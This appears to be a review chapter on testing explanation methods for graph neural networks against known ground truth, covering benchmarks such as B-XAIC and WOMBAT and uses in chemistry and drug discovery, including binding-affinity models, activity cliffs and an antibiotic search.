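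## Testing explainers where the right answer is known

Fidelity scores require no known answer, but they depend on how a researcher removes part of a graph. Researchers can also test an explainer by labeling graphs with a known rule, training a network on them and checking whether the explainer marks the atoms or edges used in the rule. This test can be misleading because the network may have learned something other than the rule. Benchmarks since 2019 differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

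### From planted motifs to molecules

Ying and colleagues introduced the first widely used tests together with GNNExplainer in 2019. They attached motifs such as houses, rings and grids to random graphs or trees and trained a GNN to predict whether a node belonged to a motif. In 2020 Luo and colleagues added BA-2Motifs, a test for classifying whole graphs.

MUTAG, the oldest molecular dataset, dates from 1991, and larger ones followed in 2019 and 2020. Proszewska and colleagues list Benzene with 12,000 molecules, Fluoride-Carbonyl with 8,700 and Alkane-Carbonyl with 1,100. The labels in these three datasets depend on whether a molecule contains simple chemical groups, so known chemistry determines which atoms an explanation should highlight.

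In 2022, *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* introduced GraphXAI, a software library that includes a graph generator, ShapeGGen. ShapeGGen joins many small subgraphs that each contain a motif, and labels each node by how many motifs lie within a chosen number of steps. The correct explanation consists of the nodes and edges of those motifs and the node features that matter. The user can also give the network a shortcut by adding a feature and setting how strongly it correlates with the label.

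### A network need not use the planted motif

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), Faber and colleagues objected to testing explainers against a planted motif, because a network can often predict the label without that motif. *BAGEL* (2022) raises the same concern. According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), Faber and colleagues tested saliency, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer, PGMExplainer (which models how the prediction depends statistically on the input) and occlusion (which hides parts of the input).

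Besides labels with several valid reasons, the project page for *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* describes two other situations in which a known answer misleads. The network may predict poorly and rely on an unrelated pattern, or randomly chosen nodes or edges may match the known answer so well that the test can't separate good explainers from bad ones.

ShapeGGen is meant to avoid these problems. But a GraphXAI test still trains a GNN and compares explanations of its predictions with the task's ground-truth explanation. If the GNN relies on a different cue, an explainer that correctly identifies that cue can be scored as wrong.

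Himmelhuber proposed choosing the reference explanation to suit the trained network. The method runs the network on several candidate motifs and selects the one that gives the most certain prediction, with a preference for small motifs. An explainer is then not penalized for omitting half of a house motif if that half is not needed for the prediction. But the method again searches for a small sufficient subgraph, so for a network that counts black and blue edges, the "correct" explanation would be a single edge.

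### 50,000 molecules and seven rules

Proszewska and colleagues published their benchmark, B-XAIC, in 2025 and revised it in 2026. They describe it as a unit test, because an explainer that misses a simple rule is unlikely to be useful on a complicated one. It contains 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, with about 35 atoms each on average. For each molecule, a network has to answer seven yes-or-no questions:

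- Does it contain boron?
- Does it contain phosphorus?
- Does it contain a halogen?
- Does it contain indole, a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring with one nitrogen?
- Does it match any of 480 PAINS patterns?
- Does it have more than four rings?
- Does it have a ring of more than six atoms?

The benchmark gives each explainer two scores. The location score measures how well the explainer ranks the atoms of the pattern above the others (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The silence score uses only molecules with no relevant atom, such as those without boron in the boron task. It is the share of these molecules in which no atom stands out. With $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ as the quartiles of the atoms' scores, an atom stands out if its score lies outside

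$$\big[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),\;\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)\,\big].$$

The separate scores matter because 98% of the molecules contain no boron, and earlier molecular benchmarks did not test explanations for such cases. The next table gives the averages over all seven tasks for a trained GIN. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution are variants of saliency that change how gradients pass back through the network. FlowX scores the paths along which messages travel. DnX and FastDnX train a simpler model to imitate the GNN and explain that model instead.

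| Explainer | Location | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Saliency | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Input times gradient | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| FlowX | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| FastDnX | 0.69 | 0.12 |
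| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| DnX | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Most gradient methods find the pattern when it is present but also single out atoms when it is absent. PGMExplainer and SubgraphX rarely make that mistake but locate patterns less well. Larger patterns are also harder than the averages suggest. On PAINS, the location score falls to 0.62 for PGMExplainer and 0.64 for SubgraphX, while integrated gradients singles out atoms in 93% of the molecules without a PAINS pattern.

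The results for bonds differ from those for atoms. PGExplainer, which scores only bonds, had the best location score (0.72) but stayed silent in only 2% of cases. Deconvolution's bond scores had a silence score of 0.38, about half that of its atom scores, so atom and bond explanations can contradict each other for the same molecule.

The silence score can miss an explainer that marks many atoms for no reason. If an explainer gives a score of 1 to one atom out of 30 and 0 to the rest, both quartiles are 0, so the atom stands out and the explainer fails the test. If it gives a score of 1 to ten atoms, $Q_3$ rises to 1, the permitted range widens to −1.5 to 2.5, and the explainer passes because no atom stands out. This may raise the scores of methods that return whole subgraphs, such as SubgraphX. The score also depends on the factor of 1.5 used to set the range. With a factor of 3, integrated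 gradients' silence score rises from 0.39 to 0.70, although it still ranks last among the ten methods that Proszewska and colleagues rechecked, and PGMExplainer still ranks first.

### Checking that the network uses the rule

B-XAIC uses trained networks, so Faber and colleagues' objection applies to it too. Proszewska and colleagues therefore tested whether the GIN relies on the intended atoms. They replaced those atoms with carbon and measured how well the network's predictions still matched the original labels. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

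| Task | Original molecules | Pattern atoms replaced with carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Phosphorus | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| Halogen | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Indole | 99.3 | 8.6 |
| PAINS | 94.0 | 39.6 |

This is strong evidence for the three tasks about single elements. For PAINS, the network must often be using something that the replacement leaves unchanged. The indole result shows less than it seems to. Indole has eight carbons and one nitrogen, so replacing its atoms with carbon changes only the nitrogen. The test shows that the network needs that nitrogen, but not whether it also uses the eight carbons that an explainer has to mark.

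The GIN also worked on unfamiliar molecules. On compounds from ZINC, a database of commercially available molecules, it scored between 98% and 100% on five tasks, 84% on PAINS and 93% on large rings. In random combinations of atoms, most of which could not exist, it detected halogens, boron, phosphorus and indole at least 98% of the time. This suggests off-distribution graphs are less of a problem for these simple rules than for most predictions.

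The large-ring task is the exception, because low location scores on it may reflect the network more than the explainers. Proszewska and colleagues stress that the GIN's F1 score exceeded 92% on every task, but this score weights each class by its size, and only 5.7% of the molecules have a large ring. A network that always predicted "no" would score about 91.6%, close to the GIN's 93.0%. Restricting the test to correct predictions barely changed most scores, but a network can classify a molecule correctly without using its large ring.

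Proszewska and colleagues also calculated the GIN's exact Shapley values, which have no sampling error, by deleting atoms in every possible combination from 22 to 100 small molecules per task. The location scores were 1.00 for single elements and 0.98 for indole, but only 0.77 for PAINS and 0.76 for large rings. One PAINS molecule scored 0.10, meaning that atoms outside the pattern mostly ranked above those in it. Because the calculation was exact, the low scores must come from what the network learned or how it responds to partial molecules.

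They also applied the calculation directly to the rules, without a network. If a molecule contains one indole, the rule gives "yes" only when all nine of the indole's atoms are present. Each atom's Shapley value is then 1/9, and the only interaction is among all nine. An explainer that reports interactions only up to pairs has to spread the credit over the 36 pairs of atoms, although no pair interacts on its own.

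### A perfect classifier with an unstable explanation

Perfect accuracy doesn't settle what a network uses either. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained GCNs, GATs and GINs to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes. Erdős–Rényi graphs place edges at random, while Barabási–Albert graphs grow node by node, and new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones. Each node had four features:

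- its degree, meaning its number of neighbors
- the average degree of its neighbors
- its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbors that are themselves joined
- its core number, the largest *k* for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least *k* neighbors.

All the neural networks reached 100% accuracy. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected GNNExplainer to rank degree highest, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions. Instead, the core number and the neighbors' degrees often scored as high or higher. The scores also changed with the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. The same instability appeared when the neural networks classified randomized versions of four real networks, including US airports and human protein interactions.

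The high scores for core number may be correct, however. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node is added with three edges, as here, almost every node has a core number of exactly 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph the core number varies, since some nodes have fewer than three neighbors. A network can therefore separate the classes by core number alone, and expecting degree to come first is an example of the mistake Faber and colleagues described.

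The changes with the random seed are harder to dismiss, but they have two possible causes. A new seed can make training produce a network that relies on other features, or it can make GNNExplainer produce a different mask. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that they can't tell which happened. Rerunning GNNExplainer on one fixed network, as Di Mauro and colleagues did when they found unstable edge rankings, would separate the two causes.

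### Networks with weights set by hand

In October 2026, Matuszek and colleagues presented WOMBAT, a set of 14 GNNs that each detect one chemical motif. They set the weights by hand instead of training the networks, which removed the uncertainty about what each network computes.

They chose the motifs from a list of 4,860 patterns that are common in biologically active compounds. Only the 1,655 patterns without rings were eligible, because standard message passing can't reliably detect rings. A message from atom *i* to atom *j* is a product of three factors:

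$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_i^\top W_{\text{from}}\big) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_j^\top W_{\text{to}}\big) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_{ij}^\top W_e\big)$$

ReLU(*z*) is max(0, *z*), and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A message is therefore nonzero only if the sender, the receiver and the bond all fit. Each atom sums its messages, adds a constant and applies ReLU again. The constant is usually negative when the network has to count neighbors.

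The network for the formyl group, which occurs in aldehydes, needs only one layer. One entry of an atom's vector becomes positive if the atom is a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen. Another becomes positive if the atom is a carbon with one hydrogen and a single bond to some other atom. The molecule contains the motif if both entries are positive for the same atom. The largest network needs seven layers.

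Matuszek and colleagues tested each network on up to five million molecules that contain its motif and more than five million that don't, including many that resemble the motif. The networks made no errors. The design also ensures that an atom whose features are all zero neither sends nor receives messages, so setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as deleting it.

### How the readout changes the ranking

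Each network comes with two readouts. Let $p_i$ be the product of the final entries for atom *i*, which is positive only if the atom meets every condition. The readouts are

$$r_1 = \max_i\, p_i, \qquad r_2 = 1 - \prod_i \max(0,\; 1 - p_i).$$

Both classify every tested molecule correctly, but they give explainers different gradients. The table shows the mean location scores over the 14 networks. Matuszek and colleagues tested Shapley value sampling and SubgraphX on at most 100 molecules per motif because they require more computation, and the other methods on up to 10,000.

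| Explainer | Readout $r_1$ | Readout $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Input times gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

Saliency drops from second place to last, although the networks make the same decisions. If only one atom meets the conditions, $r_2$ equals min(1, *p*), which saturates like the three-atom OR rule. Integrated gradients avoids saturation, but it scores lower under $r_1$, where the maximum leaves a second copy of the motif without a gradient.

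An explainer with a high mean score can still be wrong for some molecules. Under $r_2$, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. Shapley value sampling did so for only two motifs. For the largest motif, it ranked the atoms perfectly in 3 of 22 molecules. More samples improved its results.

### Credit for an atom that makes no difference

Integrated gradients failed most often on motif 4, an ester linked to a nitrogen with two ethyl groups. It ranked the atoms perfectly in 964 of 1,137 molecules, or 85%. In one failure, the nitrogen also carries a methyl group outside the motif, and the methyl carbon scored higher than some of the motif's atoms.

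Matuszek and colleagues traced the error through the weights. The network has separate units for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbors. At point τ on the path from the all-zero reference, each message is a product of three factors scaled by τ, so it equals τ³, and the unit for four carbons computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\tau^3 - 3).$$

The unit switches on when τ³ exceeds ¾, at τ ≈ 0.91. Above that point, strengthening any of the four carbons, including the methyl carbon, raises the unit's value. Later layers pass the increase on once their own units switch on. The output's gradient with respect to the methyl carbon becomes positive at about τ = 0.96 and peaks near 0.98, and integrated gradients adds this gradient to the atom's score. Removing the methyl group would not change the prediction, because the nitrogen would then have three carbon neighbors and the other unit would take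 over.

This network's output does respond to the methyl carbon, as integrated gradients indicates, because the prediction can drop to 0 when that carbon is at partial strength. But this happens only at inputs that represent no molecule, so the method would give the wrong answer to a chemist who asks whether the methyl group matters.

Matuszek and colleagues deliberately made the problem worse by building another network for the formyl group. It has four extra layers in which every neighbor helps pass signals along without adding information. The new network classified a million test molecules correctly, but integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of the molecules with the motif, compared with all of them for the original network. The mean score for integrated gradients on the new network was still 0.97, so a high average does not rule out an error in almost every molecule.

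### Bonds that look identical to PGExplainer

PGExplainer scores each bond from the final vectors of its two atoms. In WOMBAT, most of these vectors are zero, including those of many motif atoms, because earlier layers have already passed the relevant signal to one central atom. All bonds between two atoms with zero vectors give PGExplainer the same input, so they get the same score whether or not they belong to the motif, and training cannot change this.

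This limit can't be the whole reason for PGExplainer's poor results. By the paper's estimate, it hardly affects small motifs, yet PGExplainer scored exactly 0.5 on 13 of the 14 networks. PGExplainer's training also often fails. For one small motif, the best settings found in a search worked in only one of seven runs.

PGExplainer learned only one motif, the formyl group, and did so imperfectly. A carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen almost always has another neighbor, so PGExplainer checked only the double bond and wrongly marked formyl anions, rare fragments with no other neighbor. It ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule when the network combined both conditions into one final signal, but in only 5% of molecules when the network moved this signal to the neighboring atoms.

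GNNExplainer failed on the same 13 motifs. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings on a single molecule, and none worked. They do not identify the cause, but it may be the thresholds in the networks. At half strength, for example, 4τ³ − 3 is well below zero, so the output stays at 0 and gradient descent has no slope to follow.

### Where the two benchmarks disagree

The same explainers score very differently in B-XAIC and WOMBAT. This is partly because WOMBAT's design is unusual, as results from another hand-set network show. That network uses a standard layer that adds up the neighbors' vectors, much like a GIN, and detects molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to oxygen). It made no errors on about a million molecules. The table gives location and silence scores.

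| Explainer | B-XAIC, trained GIN | WOMBAT, readout $r_2$ | Hand-set network, standard layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85, 0.39 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71, 0.15 |
| Saliency | 0.85, 0.51 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.79, 0.06 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.83, 0.48 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.65, 0.36 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74, 0.94 | 0.89, not scored | 0.66, not scored |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.54, 1.00 | 0.71, 0.15 |

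The disagreement about silence probably comes from differences between the networks. When the motif is absent, a WOMBAT network outputs 0 and small changes to the input don't change that, so there is nothing to attribute. As Proszewska and colleagues note, a trained GIN's output can vary with many atoms even when none of them matters for the label. An explainer that singles out some of these atoms fails the silence test but may be describing the GIN correctly. For example, the hand-set network with the standard layer answers "no" for a molecule with fluorine but no carbonyl, but the fluorine still raises the network's output, so a faithful explainer should mark it.

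The location scores are also low for this network, and here some of the errors come from the explainers. The network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros, so replacing an oxygen's features with zeros changes nothing. Integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling therefore assign no importance to the carbonyl oxygen, although the network can't detect the group without it. SubgraphX returns only one connected piece, but the two groups may lie at opposite ends of the molecule.

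Neither benchmark gives a general ranking of explainers. B-XAIC tests the kind of network that chemists use, but for PAINS and rings it can't fully separate the explainer's errors from the network's. WOMBAT can separate them, but it covers only 14 ringless motifs and uses an architecture that nobody uses for prediction. Matuszek and colleagues strongly caution against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard. They show that a failure can happen and why, but say that WOMBAT can't establish how common it is in trained networks. The 15% failure rate of integrated gradients on motif 4, for example, applies only to the one network tested.

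## What explanations have shown in chemistry and drug discovery

Chemists rarely know which atoms a trained network ought to rely on, so they usually can't score explanations the way B-XAIC and WOMBAT do. But they can use an explanation to make a prediction they can test, such as which altered molecule the network will get wrong or which untested compound will kill bacteria. Published studies differ a lot in how thoroughly they tested such predictions.

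### Perfect scores for the wrong reason

In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues asked whether networks that predict binding perfectly have learned what causes it. Nobody knows the full rule that determines which molecules bind to a real protein, so they invented 16 rules, each built from up to four of ten chemical groups. For each rule, they labeled the molecules from ZINC that satisfied it as "binding".

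They also balanced each dataset to remove the obvious biases. With two groups A and B, a molecule can have both, only A, only B or neither, and each dataset contained 1,200 molecules of each kind, so the presence of A gave no information about whether B was present. For each rule, they trained two networks, an earlier graph convolution network (GC) and the message-passing network of Gilmer and colleagues (MPNN), and explained the predictions of both with integrated gradients.

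The table gives results for six of the rules. "Prediction" measures how well the network separated the two classes in held-out molecules, and "attribution" measures how well the atom scores ranked the rule's atoms above the others. Both measures are 1 for a perfect result and 0.5 for chance. Where a rule requires a group to be absent, the researchers reversed the signs of the atom scores, since that group's atoms should lower the prediction.

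| Rule | GC: prediction | GC: attribution | MPNN: prediction | MPNN: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No primary amine | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Unbranched alkane and no ether and primary amine and carbonyl | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

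A low attribution score could mean that the network did not follow the rule, or that it did and integrated gradients explained it inaccurately. The second can happen, since integrated gradients scored only 0.71 on Matuszek and colleagues' hand-set network for fluorine and carbonyl. That score lies between the two in the table for nearly the same rule.

McCloskey and colleagues settled the question by trying to make the networks fail. They edited molecules at atoms that had received high scores but lay outside the rule. One molecule with a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group had a predicted binding probability of 0.97, with misplaced scores on several ring atoms. After they changed those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away, the molecule still satisfied the rule, but the prediction fell to 0.20. In a molecule for a different rule, changing a carbonyl's double bond to a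 single bond lowered the prediction from 0.97 to 0.018. They found at least one such failure for every rule that lacked a high attribution score.

The attacks prove that the networks had not learned these rules. ZINC contains only some of the possible molecules, so other fragments still correlate with a rule even after the groups named in the rule have been balanced. It is less clear how much the attributions helped to find the failures. Small edits often flip a network's prediction even when attributions don't guide them. In the comparison by Villia and colleagues, random search flipped the prediction for every BA-2Motifs graph. Equally small edits at atoms with unremarkable attribution scores would have been a useful control.

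The paper turns this procedure into a test for real datasets. A chemist with a hypothesis about which groups make molecules bind to a protein relabels the dataset's molecules according to that hypothesis, trains a network on the new labels and checks the attributions. For ADRB2, a receptor that many drugs target, the hypothesis was a benzene ring together with a two-carbon chain on a charged amine. In the dataset, 934 molecules fit this description and 14,290 did not. The network's prediction score was 1.0, but its attribution score was 0.11, far below chance, because only the charged amine consistently stood out. Editing one molecule so that it no longer fit the rule lowered its prediction only from 0.999 to 0.995.

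This result shows that even if the hypothesis were true, a network could predict binding perfectly for these molecules without learning it, so a chemist could not infer the cause of binding from the network. The result is not evidence against the hypothesis.

Simpler models have the same problem. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) examined logistic regression, random forests and other models that use a fingerprint, a list of the small fragments in a molecule. Many of them predicted very well on artificially labeled datasets, but their attribution scores were much lower and varied widely between molecules. Here too, knowing which atoms had wrongly received credit helped the researchers construct molecules that the models predicted incorrectly.

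### Whether an affinity model uses the protein

Some networks predict how strongly a small molecule, the ligand, binds to a protein. Their input is a graph of the ligand and protein together, usually built from an X-ray structure, with edges within the ligand, within the protein and between the two. A network that has learned how binding works should depend on the edges between the two, called interaction edges. Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023), in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, tested whether six GNNs do, using GNNExplainer and EdgeSHAPer, which estimates a Shapley value for each edge.

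*Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities* counted how many of the 25 edges that the explainer ranked highest in each test complex were of each kind. The table draws on the paper's supplement. "Ligand" is the average share of ligand edges, and "interaction" is the average share of interaction edges, first for weakly binding ligands and then for strongly binding ones. The last column is the root-mean-square error of the predictions.

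| Network | EdgeSHAPer: ligand | EdgeSHAPer: interaction | GNNExplainer: ligand | GNNExplainer: interaction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 69.9% | 20.2% → 22.4% | 50.9% | 25.2% → 53.2% | 1.28 |
| GAT | 65.6% | 16.8% → 23.6% | 63.5% | 26.0% → 30.8% | 1.23 |
| GIN | 59.5% | 16.8% → 30.0% | 69.1% | 24.1% → 22.2% | 1.37 |
| GINE (GIN with edge features) | 62.3% | 28.0% → 27.2% | 70.6% | 18.5% → 29.4% | 1.40 |
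| GraphSAGE | 69.2% | 19.5% → 20.0% | 62.2% | 22.1% → 35.0% | 1.23 |
| GC-GNN | 44.8% | 33.7% → 51.6% | 42.8% | 40.8% → 58.2% | 1.35 |

In five of the six networks, most of the top edges lie inside the ligand. Edges within the protein make up 4% to 16% of the top edges on average. Mastropietro and colleagues conclude that the networks largely memorize ligands, but not proteins, and that some of them give more weight to interactions when they predict high affinities.

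The second conclusion is well supported for GC-GNN, where both explainers show a large shift. For the GCN and the GIN, the result depends on the explainer. The GCN's interaction share rises by 28 percentage points with GNNExplainer but by only 2 with EdgeSHAPer, and for the GIN the explainers differ even on the direction of the change.

Edge counts also cannot show that the networks "memorize". A network may rank ligand edges highly because it recalls similar ligands from training, or because it uses something general such as the ligand's size. The counts also depend on the ligand's share of the edges in each graph. If the ligand had 60% of all edges, it would be unremarkable for it to have 60% of the top edges. Comparisons between the networks avoid this second problem because all six used the same training and test complexes.

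Greater use of interactions did not make predictions more accurate. GC-GNN had a larger error than three networks that relied more on the ligand. All six networks predicted medium affinities far more accurately (errors of 0.53 to 0.90) than low and high ones (errors of 1.47 to 1.74). Predictions that always stay close to the average would produce this pattern.

### Activity cliffs

Adding one chlorine atom to a drug candidate can change its potency a hundredfold. Such a pair of compounds is an activity cliff, which *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* (2023) defines as two compounds with similar structures but very different binding affinities for the same target.

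Activity cliffs, pairs of similar molecules with very different potencies, are useful for testing attributions because researchers can work out which atoms matter from the measurements, without planting a rule in the data or relabeling it. Software finds the largest substructure the two molecules share. The remaining atoms must be responsible for the difference in potency, so an explainer should score them higher in the more potent molecule.

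GNNs have done badly on this test. In a 2022 benchmark built from measured cliffs, attributions for classical machine learning models tended to be better than those for GNNs, and no method worked consistently on unseen examples. Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023) also describe the performance of established attribution methods as low so far.

These failures may come from the network rather than the explainers. A network that misses a cliff predicts nearly the same potency for both molecules, so a faithful explanation has almost no difference to explain. Missed cliffs are common. When researchers compared 24 machine learning approaches on 30 protein targets, all of them had difficulty with cliff compounds, and deep learning did worse than models that used precomputed molecular properties. A fair test of explainers would need to use only pairs whose difference in potency the network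 predicts correctly.

Even then, some credit can rightly go to the shared atoms. Suppose two "molecules" in the three-atom AND network both have *a* = 1, and only the second has *b* = 1. With the all-zero reference, integrated gradients gives *a* half of the difference between their outputs, although both molecules have it. This is defensible because *b* raises the output only when *a* is present, but a cliff benchmark would count it as an error. Using the first molecule as the reference replaces the blank input with a real molecule and gives all the credit to *b*, which is what a chemist comparing the two wants to know. This works most easily when the atoms of the two molecules match one to one, as when a chlorine replaces a fluorine. If the second molecule has extra atoms, the reference again needs blank atoms to match them.

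### Fragments in place of atoms

Chemists usually improve a compound by replacing whole groups of atoms, so a ranking of single carbon atoms offers them little guidance. In *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, Almeida and Pöhner (2026) therefore used fragments instead of atoms as the nodes of the input graph. They cut each molecule with BRICS, a set of 16 rules for bonds that chemists know how to form. Each node's features are the sum of its atoms' features, and all edges between fragments are alike. Any ordinary GNN and any explainer can then run on the smaller graph.

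They used three sets of molecules:

- **BACE:** 1,512 compounds tested against an enzyme involved in Alzheimer's disease
- **BBBP:** 1,965 compounds from the blood–brain barrier data
- **PTR1:** 250 compounds from the literature, tested against an enzyme of the parasite that causes sleeping sickness.

BACE was used for both classification and regression, which made four tasks in total, each with four kinds of network. The test molecules had core ring systems that did not occur in the training data. Fragment graphs gave better predictions than atom graphs in 11 of the 16 comparisons. They were also smaller, since an average BACE molecule has 7 nodes as a fragment graph and 34 as an atom graph. On PTR1, however, every network had a larger squared error than a constant guess, so the explanations for that task describe networks that barely predict potency.

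Almeida and Pöhner judged the explanations by hit rate and concentration. The hit rate is the share of molecules in which the highest-scoring fragment contains a group that published studies link to activity. Permeability has no such group, so for BBBP a hit means that the top fragment is suitably polar or nonpolar for the predicted class. Concentration measures whether one fragment dominates. It is the Gini coefficient of the absolute scores divided by the largest value possible for that number of fragments, so it runs from 0 (all scores equal) to 1 (only one fragment has a nonzero score). For example, scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a Gini coefficient of 0.45. The maximum for four fragments is 0.75, so the concentration is 0.6.

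The next table gives both measures for integrated gradients. "Atoms, added up" means the network worked on atoms and the researchers then summed the atom scores within each fragment.

| Data | Explanation | Hit rate | Hit rate by chance | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | Atoms | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| BACE | Atoms, added up | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| BACE | Fragment graph | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
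| BBBP | Atoms | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| BBBP | Atoms, added up | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| BBBP | Fragment graph | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| PTR1 | Atoms | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| PTR1 | Atoms, added up | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| PTR1 | Fragment graph | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

On BACE, the fragment graph had the lowest hit rate. Almeida and Pöhner reply that the result for summed atom scores depends on arbitrary choices. Atom scores within a fragment often have opposite signs and cancel, so it matters whether one adds the scores or their absolute values. It also matters whether one divides the sum by the fragment's size. Across the four combinations, the hit rate on BACE ranged from 0.22 to 0.43. A fragment graph avoids these choices but still requires choosing an explainer. With GNNExplainer, the hit rate was 0.48 for the fragment graph and 0.35 for single atoms. The two explainers' rankings of fragments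 in the same molecule had an average correlation of only 0.33 on BACE and 0.27 on BBBP.

The rules for cutting molecules into fragments also limit the hit rate. Hydroxyethylamine, the group a chemist would name first for BACE, occurs in 52% of the test molecules, and BRICS cuts through it in all of them. No method could have reached a hit rate above 0.87 on BACE. On PTR1 the maximum was 0.78, or 18 of 23 molecules, and all three approaches found the same 18, so the test could not distinguish between them.

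The hit rates may also make the explanations look better than they are. Almeida and Pöhner ignored the fragment boundaries and checked how well the scores ranked the atoms of each known group above other atoms. The median for BACE was 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. They do not claim that the fragment graph recovers known groups better, and they leave a test of faithfulness to future work.

An explanation that concentrates its scores on a small part of the molecule is easy to act on, but it isn't always better. Crossing the blood–brain barrier depends on properties of the whole molecule, so a faithful explanation may have to spread its scores across much of it. Concentration also depends on the explainer's design. GNNExplainer's scores were less concentrated than those from integrated gradients in every comparison, which Almeida and Pöhner attribute to GNNExplainer's penalties on size and entropy.

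Summing the features also has a drawback, because it discards how the atoms in a fragment are arranged. Two rings that carry the same two chlorine atoms in different positions get identical nodes, so the network can't distinguish them. A change as small as moving a chlorine around a ring can produce an activity cliff.

### Explanations that chemists preferred

Musiał and colleagues asked chemists to vote on explanations of solubility, instead of using hit rates as a proxy for their judgment. The explanations from SEAL, their network that adds up fragment contributions, won the most votes for 14 of 19 compounds. The study's design makes this result more informative than most such polls. All participants had at least a master's degree in chemistry and did not know which method had produced which picture. Every picture marked about half of the atoms, so no method could win by marking fewer.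 Two of the nine pictures were controls, one marking random atoms and the other random fragments.

The random fragments are the more important control. SEAL gives all atoms in a fragment the same score, so its pictures highlight whole groups, while the other explainers often mark scattered atoms. Chemists might prefer to see whole groups highlighted, wherever in the molecule they are. But SEAL still came first for most compounds when random fragments were among the options, so that preference alone can't explain its success.

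The comparison also involved different networks, since SEAL explains its own predictions and the other methods explained another network. If that network was the GIN, as in the paper's benchmark tests, the chemists preferred the explanations from SEAL even though it predicted solubility less accurately. SEAL may have learned a simpler account of solubility, similar to the one chemists learn.

Musiał and colleagues also measured sufficiency and necessity for two properties, and one result illustrates why they distrust these scores. For hERG inhibition, they kept only the 10% of atoms that each explainer ranked highest. The predicted class changed for 9% of molecules with SEAL and for 49% with each of the six other explainers. Methods that mark different atoms should not all produce the same figure, but they would if the network put nearly every masked molecule into the same class, whichever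 atoms remained. The 49% would then measure only how the network responds to incomplete molecules, not the quality of the explanations.

### A new class of antibiotics

The most prominent use of explanations in drug discovery went on to experiments in animals. Wong and Collins (2023), in *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*, describe how their team searched for compounds that kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes abscesses and sepsis:

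1. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for their effect on the bacterium's growth and for toxicity to three types of human cells.
2. They trained GNNs on the results and used them to predict the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds.
3. They kept compounds with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, a novel structure and suitable properties for a drug, which left 3,646.
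4. They computed explanations, which they call rationales, for 380 of these and tested compounds from this group in the laboratory.
5. They chose one promising rationale, which two of the compounds shared, for detailed study.

A search program finds a rationale by repeatedly removing atoms and bonds from a molecule and running the network on what is left. A substructure qualifies if it accounts for a large part of the original score. The search therefore looks for a sufficient subgraph, much as SubgraphX looks for a subgraph with a high Shapley value.

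Both compounds worked against bacteria that resist several drugs, including methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA). They disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. One of them reduced MRSA in two mouse models. These results were measured on the compounds themselves, so they would hold even if the rationale had nothing to do with how the network reached its predictions. Wong and Collins add that the compounds' clinical potential depends on further tests, for example against other pathogens and in the presence of serum proteins.

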